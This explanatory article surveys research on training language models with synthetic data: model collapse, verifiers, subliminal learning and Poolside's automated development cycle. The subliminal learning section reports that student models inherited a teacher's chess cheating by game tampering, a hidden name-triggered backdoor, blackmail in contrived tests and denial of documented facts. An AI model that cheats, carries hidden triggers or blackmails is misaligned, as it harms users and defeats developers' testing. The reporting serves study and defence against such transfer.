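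The intermediate states allow partial credit. Suppose a task has three checkpoints, and four failed attempts reach zero, one, one and two of them. With a pass-or-fail reward, all four would score zero and GRPO would have no training signal. Explorer-Zero gives them 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, so training can favour the attempt that got furthest.

On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.7% of tasks. The best rival self-play method reached 51.9%, and reinforcement learning on human-made tasks reached 62.7%. AppWorld's creators had spent five months producing their data, so getting within 3 points without human-made training tasks could save a lot of work. Self-play followed by training on human-made tasks also worked better than training on human-made tasks alone in all three environments that Liu and colleagues tested. However,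 people had built those environments, and the agent could practise only what their software allowed.

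## Model collapse: what happens when models train on their predecessors' output

R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model got worse in its fourth round of training on its own answers, even though a majority vote filtered the data. Model collapse, the broader loss of variety and accuracy over generations of models, became widely known in July 2024 through an experiment published in *Nature*. Later work suggests that collapse depends mostly on whether developers keep the older human text and whether anything checks the generated text.

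### The experiment behind the claim

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

1. They fine-tuned the model on the real articles.
2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This gave them an artificial collection of the same size.
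3. They fine-tuned the next generation on the artificial collection, again starting from a pretrained model, and had it write the collection for the generation after that.

They measured the damage by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When the team kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. When it added a random 10% of the original text to every generation's training set, and trained for ten passes instead of five, the decline was minor. (The paper also gives a perplexity of 34 for the model trained on real articles, so the absolute values are uncertain.)

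The generated samples look worse than the perplexity scores would suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity. Still, even the later generations had lower perplexity than OPT-125m's 115 before any fine-tuning, so they had learned a good deal about Wikipedia from artificial text.

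### Why the spread shrinks

The basic mechanism doesn't require a neural network. Draw M numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them, draw M numbers from the fit, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the drawn numbers as probable as possible, uses the sample's own mean x̄ and this variance:

s² = (1/M) × sum of (xᵢ − x̄)²

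This is too small on average, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Exactly how much too small follows from an identity:

sum of (xᵢ − μ)² = sum of (xᵢ − x̄)² + M(x̄ − μ)²

The left side averages Mσ². The last term averages σ², because the mean of M numbers has a variance of σ²/M. That leaves (M − 1)σ² for the remaining sum, and dividing by M gives

expected s² = (1 − 1/M)σ²

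This loss recurs in every generation, so the expected variance after n generations is (1 − 1/M)ⁿσ². After 100 generations, about 37% of the variance remains if M = 100, and 99% if M = 10,000.

The variance usually shrinks faster than the average suggests, because a few chains that keep a high variance raise the average. In a typical chain with M = 100, only about 13% of the variance is left after 100 generations. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M stops the average from shrinking, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually. With this correction, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors tends to reduce it. For instance, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original variance.

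Rare cases disappear first. Suppose the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and the mean has not changed. The share of draws more than one original standard deviation from the mean falls from 32% to 10%. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million.

A model can lose rare words when it trains on its predecessor's output. If a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 words will not contain it. A model that only counts words would then give it a probability of zero, and the word could not appear in later samples. A neural network never assigns exactly zero, so it loses rare words more gradually. Facts about small groups of people are also rare enough to be at risk.

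*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to estimate early the chance that a model's coverage of rare cases will drop below a chosen fraction within a given number of rounds. The estimate allows for chains of models whose coverage recovers.

### Slow in theory, fast in some experiments

With large samples, total collapse should take a very long time, although rare cases would disappear much sooner. In the word-counting model, the expected number of generations until only one outcome is left is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this result to the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text and conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total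 collapse.

Yet some experiments produce heavy repetition within ten generations, partly because of how researchers generate the text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Rare wording then drops out at every generation, however large the sample. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a low temperature setting, which favours a model's most probable tokens, has a similar effect.

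Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found a stranger cause in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the one with the highest ratio of probability to random number. Researchers who want repeatable results can set a seed, a starting value that fixes the random numbers. But if the whole batch shares one seed, every text in it gets the same random numbers at the same position. A token with a low random number then appears at that position in many unrelated texts, and fine-tuning on those texts makes it more probable. If the next generation reuses the seed, the token gets the same low number, and its increased probability makes its ratio even higher.

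Liu and Han varied the two conditions separately. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 continuations from the previous generation's model, then measured how many four-word sequences were unique.

| One seed for the whole batch | Seeds reused every generation | Unique at the start | Unique after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98.1% | 15.2% |
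| Yes | No | 98.1% | 95.5% |
| No | Yes | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| No | No | 99.9% | 99.9% |

When requests shared the same seed, seven models from five families fell to between 4.5% and 38%. In some chains, a single phrase ended up in nearly every text. Giving each request its own seed prevented this, and five of the eight models tested then drifted only slowly, as the theory predicts. The other three became incoherent while their wording stayed varied, so counting repeated phrases can miss a serious decline.

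Liu and Han also found signs of the fault in data released with a peer-reviewed study of collapse in a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model. The fault can't explain the *Nature* result, because that study used beam search, which makes no random draws. But some published rates of collapse may partly reflect a software setting.

Image generators can also fail by copying their training data. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained each generation of models on small images made by the previous one. Early models produced new images, but later ones mostly copied their training set, long before the images' variance became negligible. Larger training sets delayed this change.

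### Replacing old data or adding to it

In Shumailov and colleagues' harsher setting, each generation's text replaced all earlier training data. Developers rarely throw away their old data, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of keeping it.

They pretrained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of the same size. In one version, the next model trained only on the new set. In the other, it trained on the original stories and every set written so far. Replacing the data raised the loss on held-out stories with each generation, and faster at a low temperature. With accumulated data, the loss stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.)

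A linear model explains the difference. Each generation estimates how d input variables determine an output, using T data points with noise of variance σ². It then produces T new outputs, with fresh noise, for the next generation. The errors after n generations are

replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Each generation adds its full noise to the noise it inherits when new data replace the old. If data accumulate instead, generation i contributes only 1/i of the training set, so its noise shifts the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum of the 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many generations there are.

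Accumulation also gives later models more data. To check whether this alone explains the benefit, the researchers considered a third case, in which the training set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The fractions are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replaced | Replaced by a growing set | Accumulated |
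|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The practical results were less clear-cut than the formula. For a model that generated faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

### Prevention or delay

Critics answer that accumulation only delays or limits the decline. Part of this dispute is over the definition of collapse. In a 2023 study of image generators by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, even though the original images stayed in the training set. They called this collapse because the models had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same graph as showing that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues,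 who include some of the same researchers, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers.

Dohmatob and colleagues make the strongest version of the criticism. They argue that adding real data generally can't make a model as good as one trained on real data alone unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes a similar point about accumulation. In the linear model, both sides are right, because the error never exceeds 1.64 times the first model's error but never returns to that first level either.

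Other disagreements are about assumptions:

- **The amount of synthetic text.** The linear model adds the same amount in every generation, and some of the other guarantees fail if output grows too fast. OpenAI's models already produced about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, according to a figure that Schaeffer and colleagues cite. That is roughly 46 trillion tokens a year, or 15% of Epoch AI's central estimate of usable human text, although much of it never reaches the public web.
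- **How much of the pile a developer uses.** The proof covers training on everything. If each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, the error seems to stabilise in experiments, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof.
- **The kind of model.** *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), by Barzilai and Shamir, proves that accumulation is enough for maximum-likelihood fitting under standard conditions, even as the real share approaches zero. The same paper constructs cases outside those conditions in which collapse comes arbitrarily fast. The constructions are artificial, but they rule out a general guarantee.

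Adding new human text, which was not done in the accumulation experiments, should also help. Keeping old data seems to prevent a runaway decline under fairly ordinary conditions, but it does not make unfiltered output useful, since the best outcome in the linear model is a limited loss. The gains from rephrased web pages in pretraining came from a different process, in which every synthetic passage had a human source.

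### What a verifier changes

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter to a similar linear model. The verifier has its own estimate of the right answer (its "knowledge center") and rejects data points too far from that estimate. Filtering removes some random error from the synthetic data but shifts what remains towards the verifier's estimate. One round improves the model if the reduction in random error outweighs the verifier's bias.

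Over many rounds, the model moves towards the verifier's knowledge center, whether or not that center is correct. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's center is 11 and the first model's estimate is 8. If each round halves the distance to the center, and random error is negligible, the estimates are 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.63, 10.81 and so on towards 11. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. If the model had started at 10.2, already closer to the truth than the verifier, every round would have made it worse. A stricter verifier only makes the model approach 11 faster.

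This matters most to a developer whose model is about as good as its judge, because early gains are then poor evidence that further rounds of training will help.

In one experiment, Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The digits degenerated when the output was unfiltered, but became sharp when a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits kept only the best 10%. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed. The generator with the strong verifier reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on the 60,000 digits. FID measures distance from real images, so lower is better, and a developer who has the real images should train on them. A verifier is useful when it contains information that the developer can't turn into training data directly, such as software tests or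 the judgment of a human expert.

The researchers also fine-tuned a 135-million-parameter language model to summarise news articles. They kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model improved over several rounds and then levelled off, while an unfiltered version showed no lasting gain.

### Code models that review their own code

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared external checks with self-review in four code models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the team fine-tuned the model on those. One external filter kept programs that Python could compile, and another applied fixed rules on length and repetition. For self-review, the model kept either the quarter of its programs that it found most predictable or the quarter it rated best.

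The table gives the share of attempts that solved problems on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark. For each kind of filter, it includes only the version that did best on this test.

| Model | Before | No filter | External filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
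| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model's final score was far below its starting score. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs external verification, but their results support this only weakly. Three of the four models ended with higher scores under self-review than under the external filters. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama scored highest with no filter.

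The external filters were probably too weak for a fair test. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 90% of the programs that passed the compile check could run, compared with 33% without a filter, but a program that runs can still give the wrong answer. In terms of Yi and colleagues' theory, the compile check provides information about Python's grammar but none about the problem the program is meant to solve. Tests like those MiniMax takes from real bug fixes would be a much stronger check.

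The main evidence against self-review is that, as training went on, the model's scores for its own programs rose while its benchmark results fell. Song and colleagues call this a rubber stamp. They also prove that if a reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, training with the filter is identical to training without it.

### Changing what the model learns from

A model can get worse at some skills without its average score showing it. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, estimated how well a Llama model had mastered separate skills in grade-school mathematics. After training on accumulated synthetic problems, the model had improved at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, but had become worse at weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. This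 is probably because a model asked for new problems mostly writes the kinds it can already handle.

Their method, KITE, therefore identifies the skills behind the model's mistakes and has the model write new problems on those skills, using sampling that gives unlikely words a better chance than usual. The model answers each problem several times, and the researchers keep the problems on which its plausible answers moderately disagree. A stronger outside model then supplies or corrects the answers. Each generation starts from the same base model and trains on all the data so far, including the original set.

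For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average over four reasoning tests rose from 71.1 to 72.9, compared with 71.9 for human-written data and 71.5 for ordinary Self-Instruct questions. The advantage is small, and even Self-Instruct did not lower the average. All the methods used the outside model and kept the old data, which may have done more to prevent collapse than the choice of problems.

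Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, changed the training loss instead. A model tends to be more confident about text it wrote itself than about unfamiliar text. Their method ignores every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9:

loss = −ln(p) if p ≤ 0.9, and 0 if p > 0.9

Training then concentrates on less predictable tokens, which preserves more of the rare material. The developer doesn't need to know which documents are synthetic, but has to choose the threshold carefully, because setting it too low in a simple simulation made the variance grow instead of shrink.

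The team tested this over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the existing text and the researchers added new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. With the new loss, models could train on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance fell below a set level. The new loss only delays the decline. Rewriting the old human text at every stage is harsher than what developers normally do.

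### Finding model-written text before training

A developer who wants to limit synthetic text first has to find it. Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a model adds to its output, would make this easier, but few models use them.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) examines whole collections instead of single documents, so errors on individual documents can average out. Its program measures the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Models tend to agree more about machine-written text. The program combines these measurements into a distance between the collection and a reference sample written before generative AI was widespread.

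The score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, even when the text came from model families not used in developing it. False alarms are the harder problem, because legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive. With a simple threshold for each field, the program raised about four times as many false alarms as intended. More careful statistics, including a threshold based on repeatedly resampling clean text, brought the false alarm rate close to the target.

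In a small fine-tuning test, the synthetic text did not measurably lower accuracy, so the filter had no loss to repair. Removing more text than was synthetic risked throwing away good material. The researchers tested only English text and mostly small generators, so it is unclear how well the method would detect polished text from a leading model.

### Has a deployed model collapsed?

There is no well-documented case of a deployed language model collapsing in this way. The experiments also differ from normal development, mostly in ways that make collapse more likely.

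| Experiment | Human text in later generations | Check on the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (*Nature*) | None, or 10% of the original | None |
| Replayed random numbers | None | Basic quality filter |
| Code models | No human-written programs | Compiling, simple rules or self-review |
| Rewritten collection with a modified loss | A new portion each time, later rewritten | None |
| KITE | Original set kept | Stronger outside model |

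KITE most closely resembles real post-training, where developers keep their old data and select answers with tests, answer keys or stronger models, but its results cover only small models and a few reasoning tests. In pretraining, developers such as NVIDIA mix synthetic text with large amounts of human text, and most of the pages they rewrite were originally written by people. They also have large collections of text from before chatbots were common, which Shumailov and colleagues describe as a first-mover advantage.

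Models have continued to improve while model-written text has spread across the web. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on pages that contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and it still became the basis for R1. This is good evidence against a sudden, general collapse but weak evidence about rare knowledge, because a model could forget a minor language or an unusual disease while its scores on popular benchmarks rose. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the most alarming predictions, but they expect some loss of rare material and consider its speed unknown. To measure it, a developer would have to test successive models on the same rare facts and compare training runs with and without the synthetic text.

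## Subliminal learning: hidden traits that pass through training data

A student model can pick up a preference that its training text never mentions. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, and one team used number lists to pass on a tendency to cheat.

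### From numbers to a favourite animal

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The teacher gets a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. It then continues lists of numbers. For example, the prompt might give 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and ask for up to ten more.
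3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A student that starts from the same model trains on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B. When they shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's answers, much less of the preference reached GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal was not just that the teacher used some numbers more often. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that earlier work also found transfer through code and mathematical reasoning traces, and that some of it involved misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend.

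The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training settings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, then collected 1,000 answers about favourite animals. The student named cats 3% of the time when training could change all its parameters, and 87% of the time when training changed only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small add-on that can alter the model in just a few directions.

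Nief and colleagues concluded from similar results that the effect was a by-product of LoRA. That now looks wrong, because Feng and colleagues got strong transfer without an adapter once they used 500,000 lists. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times was much less effective for students with large adapters. A plausible reason is that a student with few lists and many adjustable parameters can memorise the lists, while a more constrained student has to learn the general change in the teacher that produced them.

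Whether a hidden trait appears can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. It mentioned them in 13.0% of answers with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. A developer who tested this student only under those last two conditions would have missed the trait.

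### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters, θ₀. The argument is short if the student learns by reducing its squared error:

1. Training on the trait moves the teacher a small distance d, to θ₀ + d.
2. This changes the teacher's output on an unrelated input by about Jd, where J records how strongly each parameter affects that output.
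3. The student takes one training step to match the teacher's new output. With a learning rate of η, the step is ηJᵀJd.
4. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|².

A squared length is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all if their outputs on the input don't differ. If d was a single training step on the trait, the student's step also improves its score on the trait or leaves it unchanged.

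Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls is a, and its output on a number prompt is a + 2b. Training raises the teacher's a to 0.1, so its number output also rises to 0.1. A student that starts from the same model is then trained to match that output. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the student to a = 0.01 and b = 0.02, giving it a slight preference for owls. But if the student started from a different model, whose number output was −a + 2b, the same training step would lower its a to −0.01.

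Real training breaks most of the theorem's assumptions. The student takes thousands of steps, and it usually trains on sampled words instead of the teacher's full probabilities. When the teacher's trait comes only from a system prompt, its parameters haven't changed.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested the assumption of a single training step on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. Its training steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that improves digit recognition, but 78% of the time they had a small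 component in that direction. When the researchers removed this component, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

The argument also fails if the teacher moves too far from the starting point it shares with the student. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports similar digit experiments in which the student improved as the teacher moved away from that point, then got worse when the teacher had moved a long way.

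*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation for teachers with a system prompt. The prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity roughly as a steering vector would, and the student learns to make a similar shift permanently. Consistent with this, steering could not make the model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to favour them from numbers either.

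### Passing on cheating and secret triggers

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the original researchers, tested traits more serious than an odd favourite animal. The team used a steering vector to make a Qwen teacher cheat at chess against an opponent it could beat only by tampering with the game. The teacher then wrote 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating vector.

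In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on the others. Such a hidden rule, called a backdoor, is hard to find in testing unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

In both experiments, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. With ordinary sampled numbers, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the French rate peaked at 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but don't claim that it happens in commercial training.

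In an experiment closer to normal practice, a teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 everyday requests, and the team removed anything about counting or spelling. A student fine-tuned on the text of these answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student scored 26.6% after training on answers that a teacher without the counting practice gave to the same requests. The best single steering vector did not match the team's strongest student at this task, so steering vectors probably explain only part of subliminal learning.

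### Teachers from a different model

In the original experiments, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and found that a preference can pass between different models, but weakly. The table counts students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student.

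| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Only the first row meets the theorem's condition. The theorem says nothing about the other rows, so these results don't contradict it.

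Traits passed between different models more easily through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, even though a filter had removed mentions of bears from the text. The student still learned from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, and transfer fell sharply when the researchers left those names out of the calculation.

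Hidden traits also pass between model families through ordinary prose, though the signal in prose may be partly readable. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model favoured, for example, the United Kingdom, and a judge model removed every answer that seemed to show this preference. Students from other families acquired the preference anyway. Later investigators found that the remaining answers contained subtle traces, which people and judge models could often identify.

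### Deleting examples or replacing them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) describes a similar problem in the company's own models. Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts. When the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, Flash inherited two of Pro's faults. It doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. These traits largely disappeared when the answers came from the models that Olmo 3's developers had used.

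The team then deleted the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, which had almost no effect on the student's confusion about the year. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with the other models' answers removed the confusion. The team found the same pattern for blackmail when they deleted or replaced the answers to 540 role-play prompts. Without these examples, the student seems to infer the behaviour from the rest of the teacher's answers, whereas replacement answers show it what to do instead.

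*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated this with open models. An NVIDIA Nemotron model blackmailed in 4.7% of tests before training on answers from Google's Gemma 4, and in 25.8% afterwards. Deleting the role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26.2%, but replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a better-behaved Qwen model cut it to 8.7%.

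In another test, Conmy trained a small Llama model on answers from a Qwen model that repeats Chinese state censorship. A filter found only four answers about sensitive Chinese topics among 20,000. Even with those four removed, the Llama model denied about 35% of documented facts on such topics, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers brought this down to about 5%.

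Google DeepMind considers its results evidence against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models had different starting parameters. Tang and colleagues' experiments weaken that argument, but the transfer they found between unrelated models was usually small. Ordinary generalisation from mild, hard-to-spot examples seems the more likely cause. Either way, developers face much the same problem, because the trait remains after the filter removes the obvious examples.

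### Gender bias in synthetic biographies

Some inherited traits are visible in the text, but only to someone who examines the whole collection. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then generated a synthetic collection and was trained on it. It either continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies or wrote new ones from three examples. In half the experiments, training restarted from an earlier model each round instead of continuing from the latest one.

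To measure bias, the team had the model choose between two professions, such as nurse or physician, for each of a set of real biographies. If it recognised 90% of female nurses but only 80% of male ones, the gap for nurses would be 10 points. The team combined the gaps into one score, which was 13.18 before any training on synthetic data. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 42.14.

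| Training | Gender gap, round 1 | Gender gap, round 5 | MMLU, round 1 | MMLU, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing, real openings | 15.84 | 19.38 | 41.97 | 32.08 |
| Continuing, three examples | 16.36 | 13.45 | 40.55 | 24.63 |
| Restarting, real openings | 17.51 | 17.92 | 42.16 | 39.14 |
| Restarting, three examples | 16.39 | 18.90 | 41.49 | 37.31 |

The gap widened in all four experiments after one round, while general knowledge barely changed. This is the best evidence for the team's claim that bias grows before other signs of model collapse appear. With real openings and continued training, the model also became progressively better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones. It was therefore exaggerating patterns already in the human data.

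Results from later rounds are less clear. In one experiment the gap returned almost to its starting level, but by then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing. In another experiment the gap jumped by several points between rounds, so some of the differences are probably noise. All the results come from one small model.

Someone tracking only perplexity, the usual measure of training progress, would have had no warning. In the experiment in the table's first row, perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55, which normally means that a model is improving. But the team measured it on each round's own training data, so it fell mainly because the synthetic biographies had become easier to predict.

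### What a developer can check

The conditions that favour subliminal learning are common in post-training. DeepSeek, for instance, had an intermediate version of R1 write solutions and then fine-tuned the same base model on them. A developer that starts from a newly pretrained model probably passes on fewer hidden traits, though Google DeepMind's experience suggests faults can still pass from one model to the next.

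Reading the data is a weak safeguard. The filter on the number lists removed everything except numbers, and the student still picked up the preference. Gisler and colleagues used a teacher that loved a particular animal to paraphrase text faithfully, and its students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. A single biography of a female nurse is also unremarkable, so a reviewer would have to count professions and descriptions across thousands of biographies to notice a bias.

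Testing the student is more informative, especially under several system prompts and against a control student whose teacher lacks the suspected trait. But such tests can detect only traits that the developer thinks to test for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that may help find other traits by examining the trained student's parameters. It identified the hidden trait in nearly every student tested.

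Google DeepMind's researchers measure known faults in the finished model, then swap teacher models on selected prompts to trace where each fault came from. Anthropic also found that rewriting answers worked better than filtering them. Microsoft AI kept model-written text out of pretraining. Google DeepMind's researchers still don't know which features of the answers left after filtering pass on a trait.

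## Poolside's five-week model: how automation shortens development, and when gains compound

Poolside, a company that makes models for programming, took its Laguna XS.2 from the start of training to release in five weeks, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Software and AI agents did much of the routine work. Generating data faster can shorten a development cycle only so far, because training still takes time. Larger gains would require each model to speed up the development of the next, and researchers disagree about whether that process would accelerate or fizzle out.

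### One development cycle

XS.2 has 33.4 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. The cycle that produced it had six steps:

1. The team collects web pages, code and other material. A model rates each web page on qualities such as how informative it is. A program then discards about a quarter of the pages as noise and draws most heavily on the best of the rest.
2. Language models write synthetic text, and judge models or test programs reject poor output. Researchers can change how this works by editing a settings file.
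3. A program called AutoMixer trains about 60 small models on different mixtures of the data. It fits formulas that predict test scores from the mixture, then searches for the mixture with the best predicted scores.
4. The team pretrains the full model on more than 30 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H200 chips.
5. Post-training starts with about 60 billion tokens of conversation, reasoning and agent work, followed by up to three passes over 40 billion tokens, mostly attempts at programming tasks. Reinforcement learning on tasks with exact checks comes last.
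6. Software tests the model automatically throughout training. For the final scores, the team ran each benchmark four times and looked for cheating.

People still chose the research questions, but AI agents designed and ran small experiments, monitored training runs, debugged problems and analysed results. Ordinary software automated much of the rest. A new scheduler found chips for a job in under a minute, where the old one could take tens of minutes. When a machine failed, a recovery program replaced it and resumed the run from the last saved version, calling an engineer only if that didn't work.

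The five weeks leave out a lot of preparation. *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1* (Kant and Warner, 2026) counts them from the start of pretraining, so most of the work on data probably came earlier. XS.2 also built on Laguna M.1, a 225.8-billion-parameter model that finished pretraining at the end of 2025, according to Poolside's *Laguna XS.2 and M.1*. About 60 people worked on the two models.

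Some of the speed came from the team having already fixed mistakes in M.1. In *The Messy Reality of Scale* (2026), Abdin and McHardy report that M.1 stopped improving after about 50,000 training steps because of a rounding error in one calculation near the model's output. The team had to find the error before training could continue. XS.2 included the fix from the start and had no further problems of this kind.

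Poolside does not break down the five weeks, but pretraining time can be roughly estimated. Pretraining XS.2 took about six operations per active parameter for each token, or 5.4 × 10²³ operations in total. If each chip performed 300 trillion operations a second, a little under a third of its maximum, pretraining would have taken about ten days. Reinforcement learning then ran for many more days, because the agent has to work through long programming tasks before its work can be scored.

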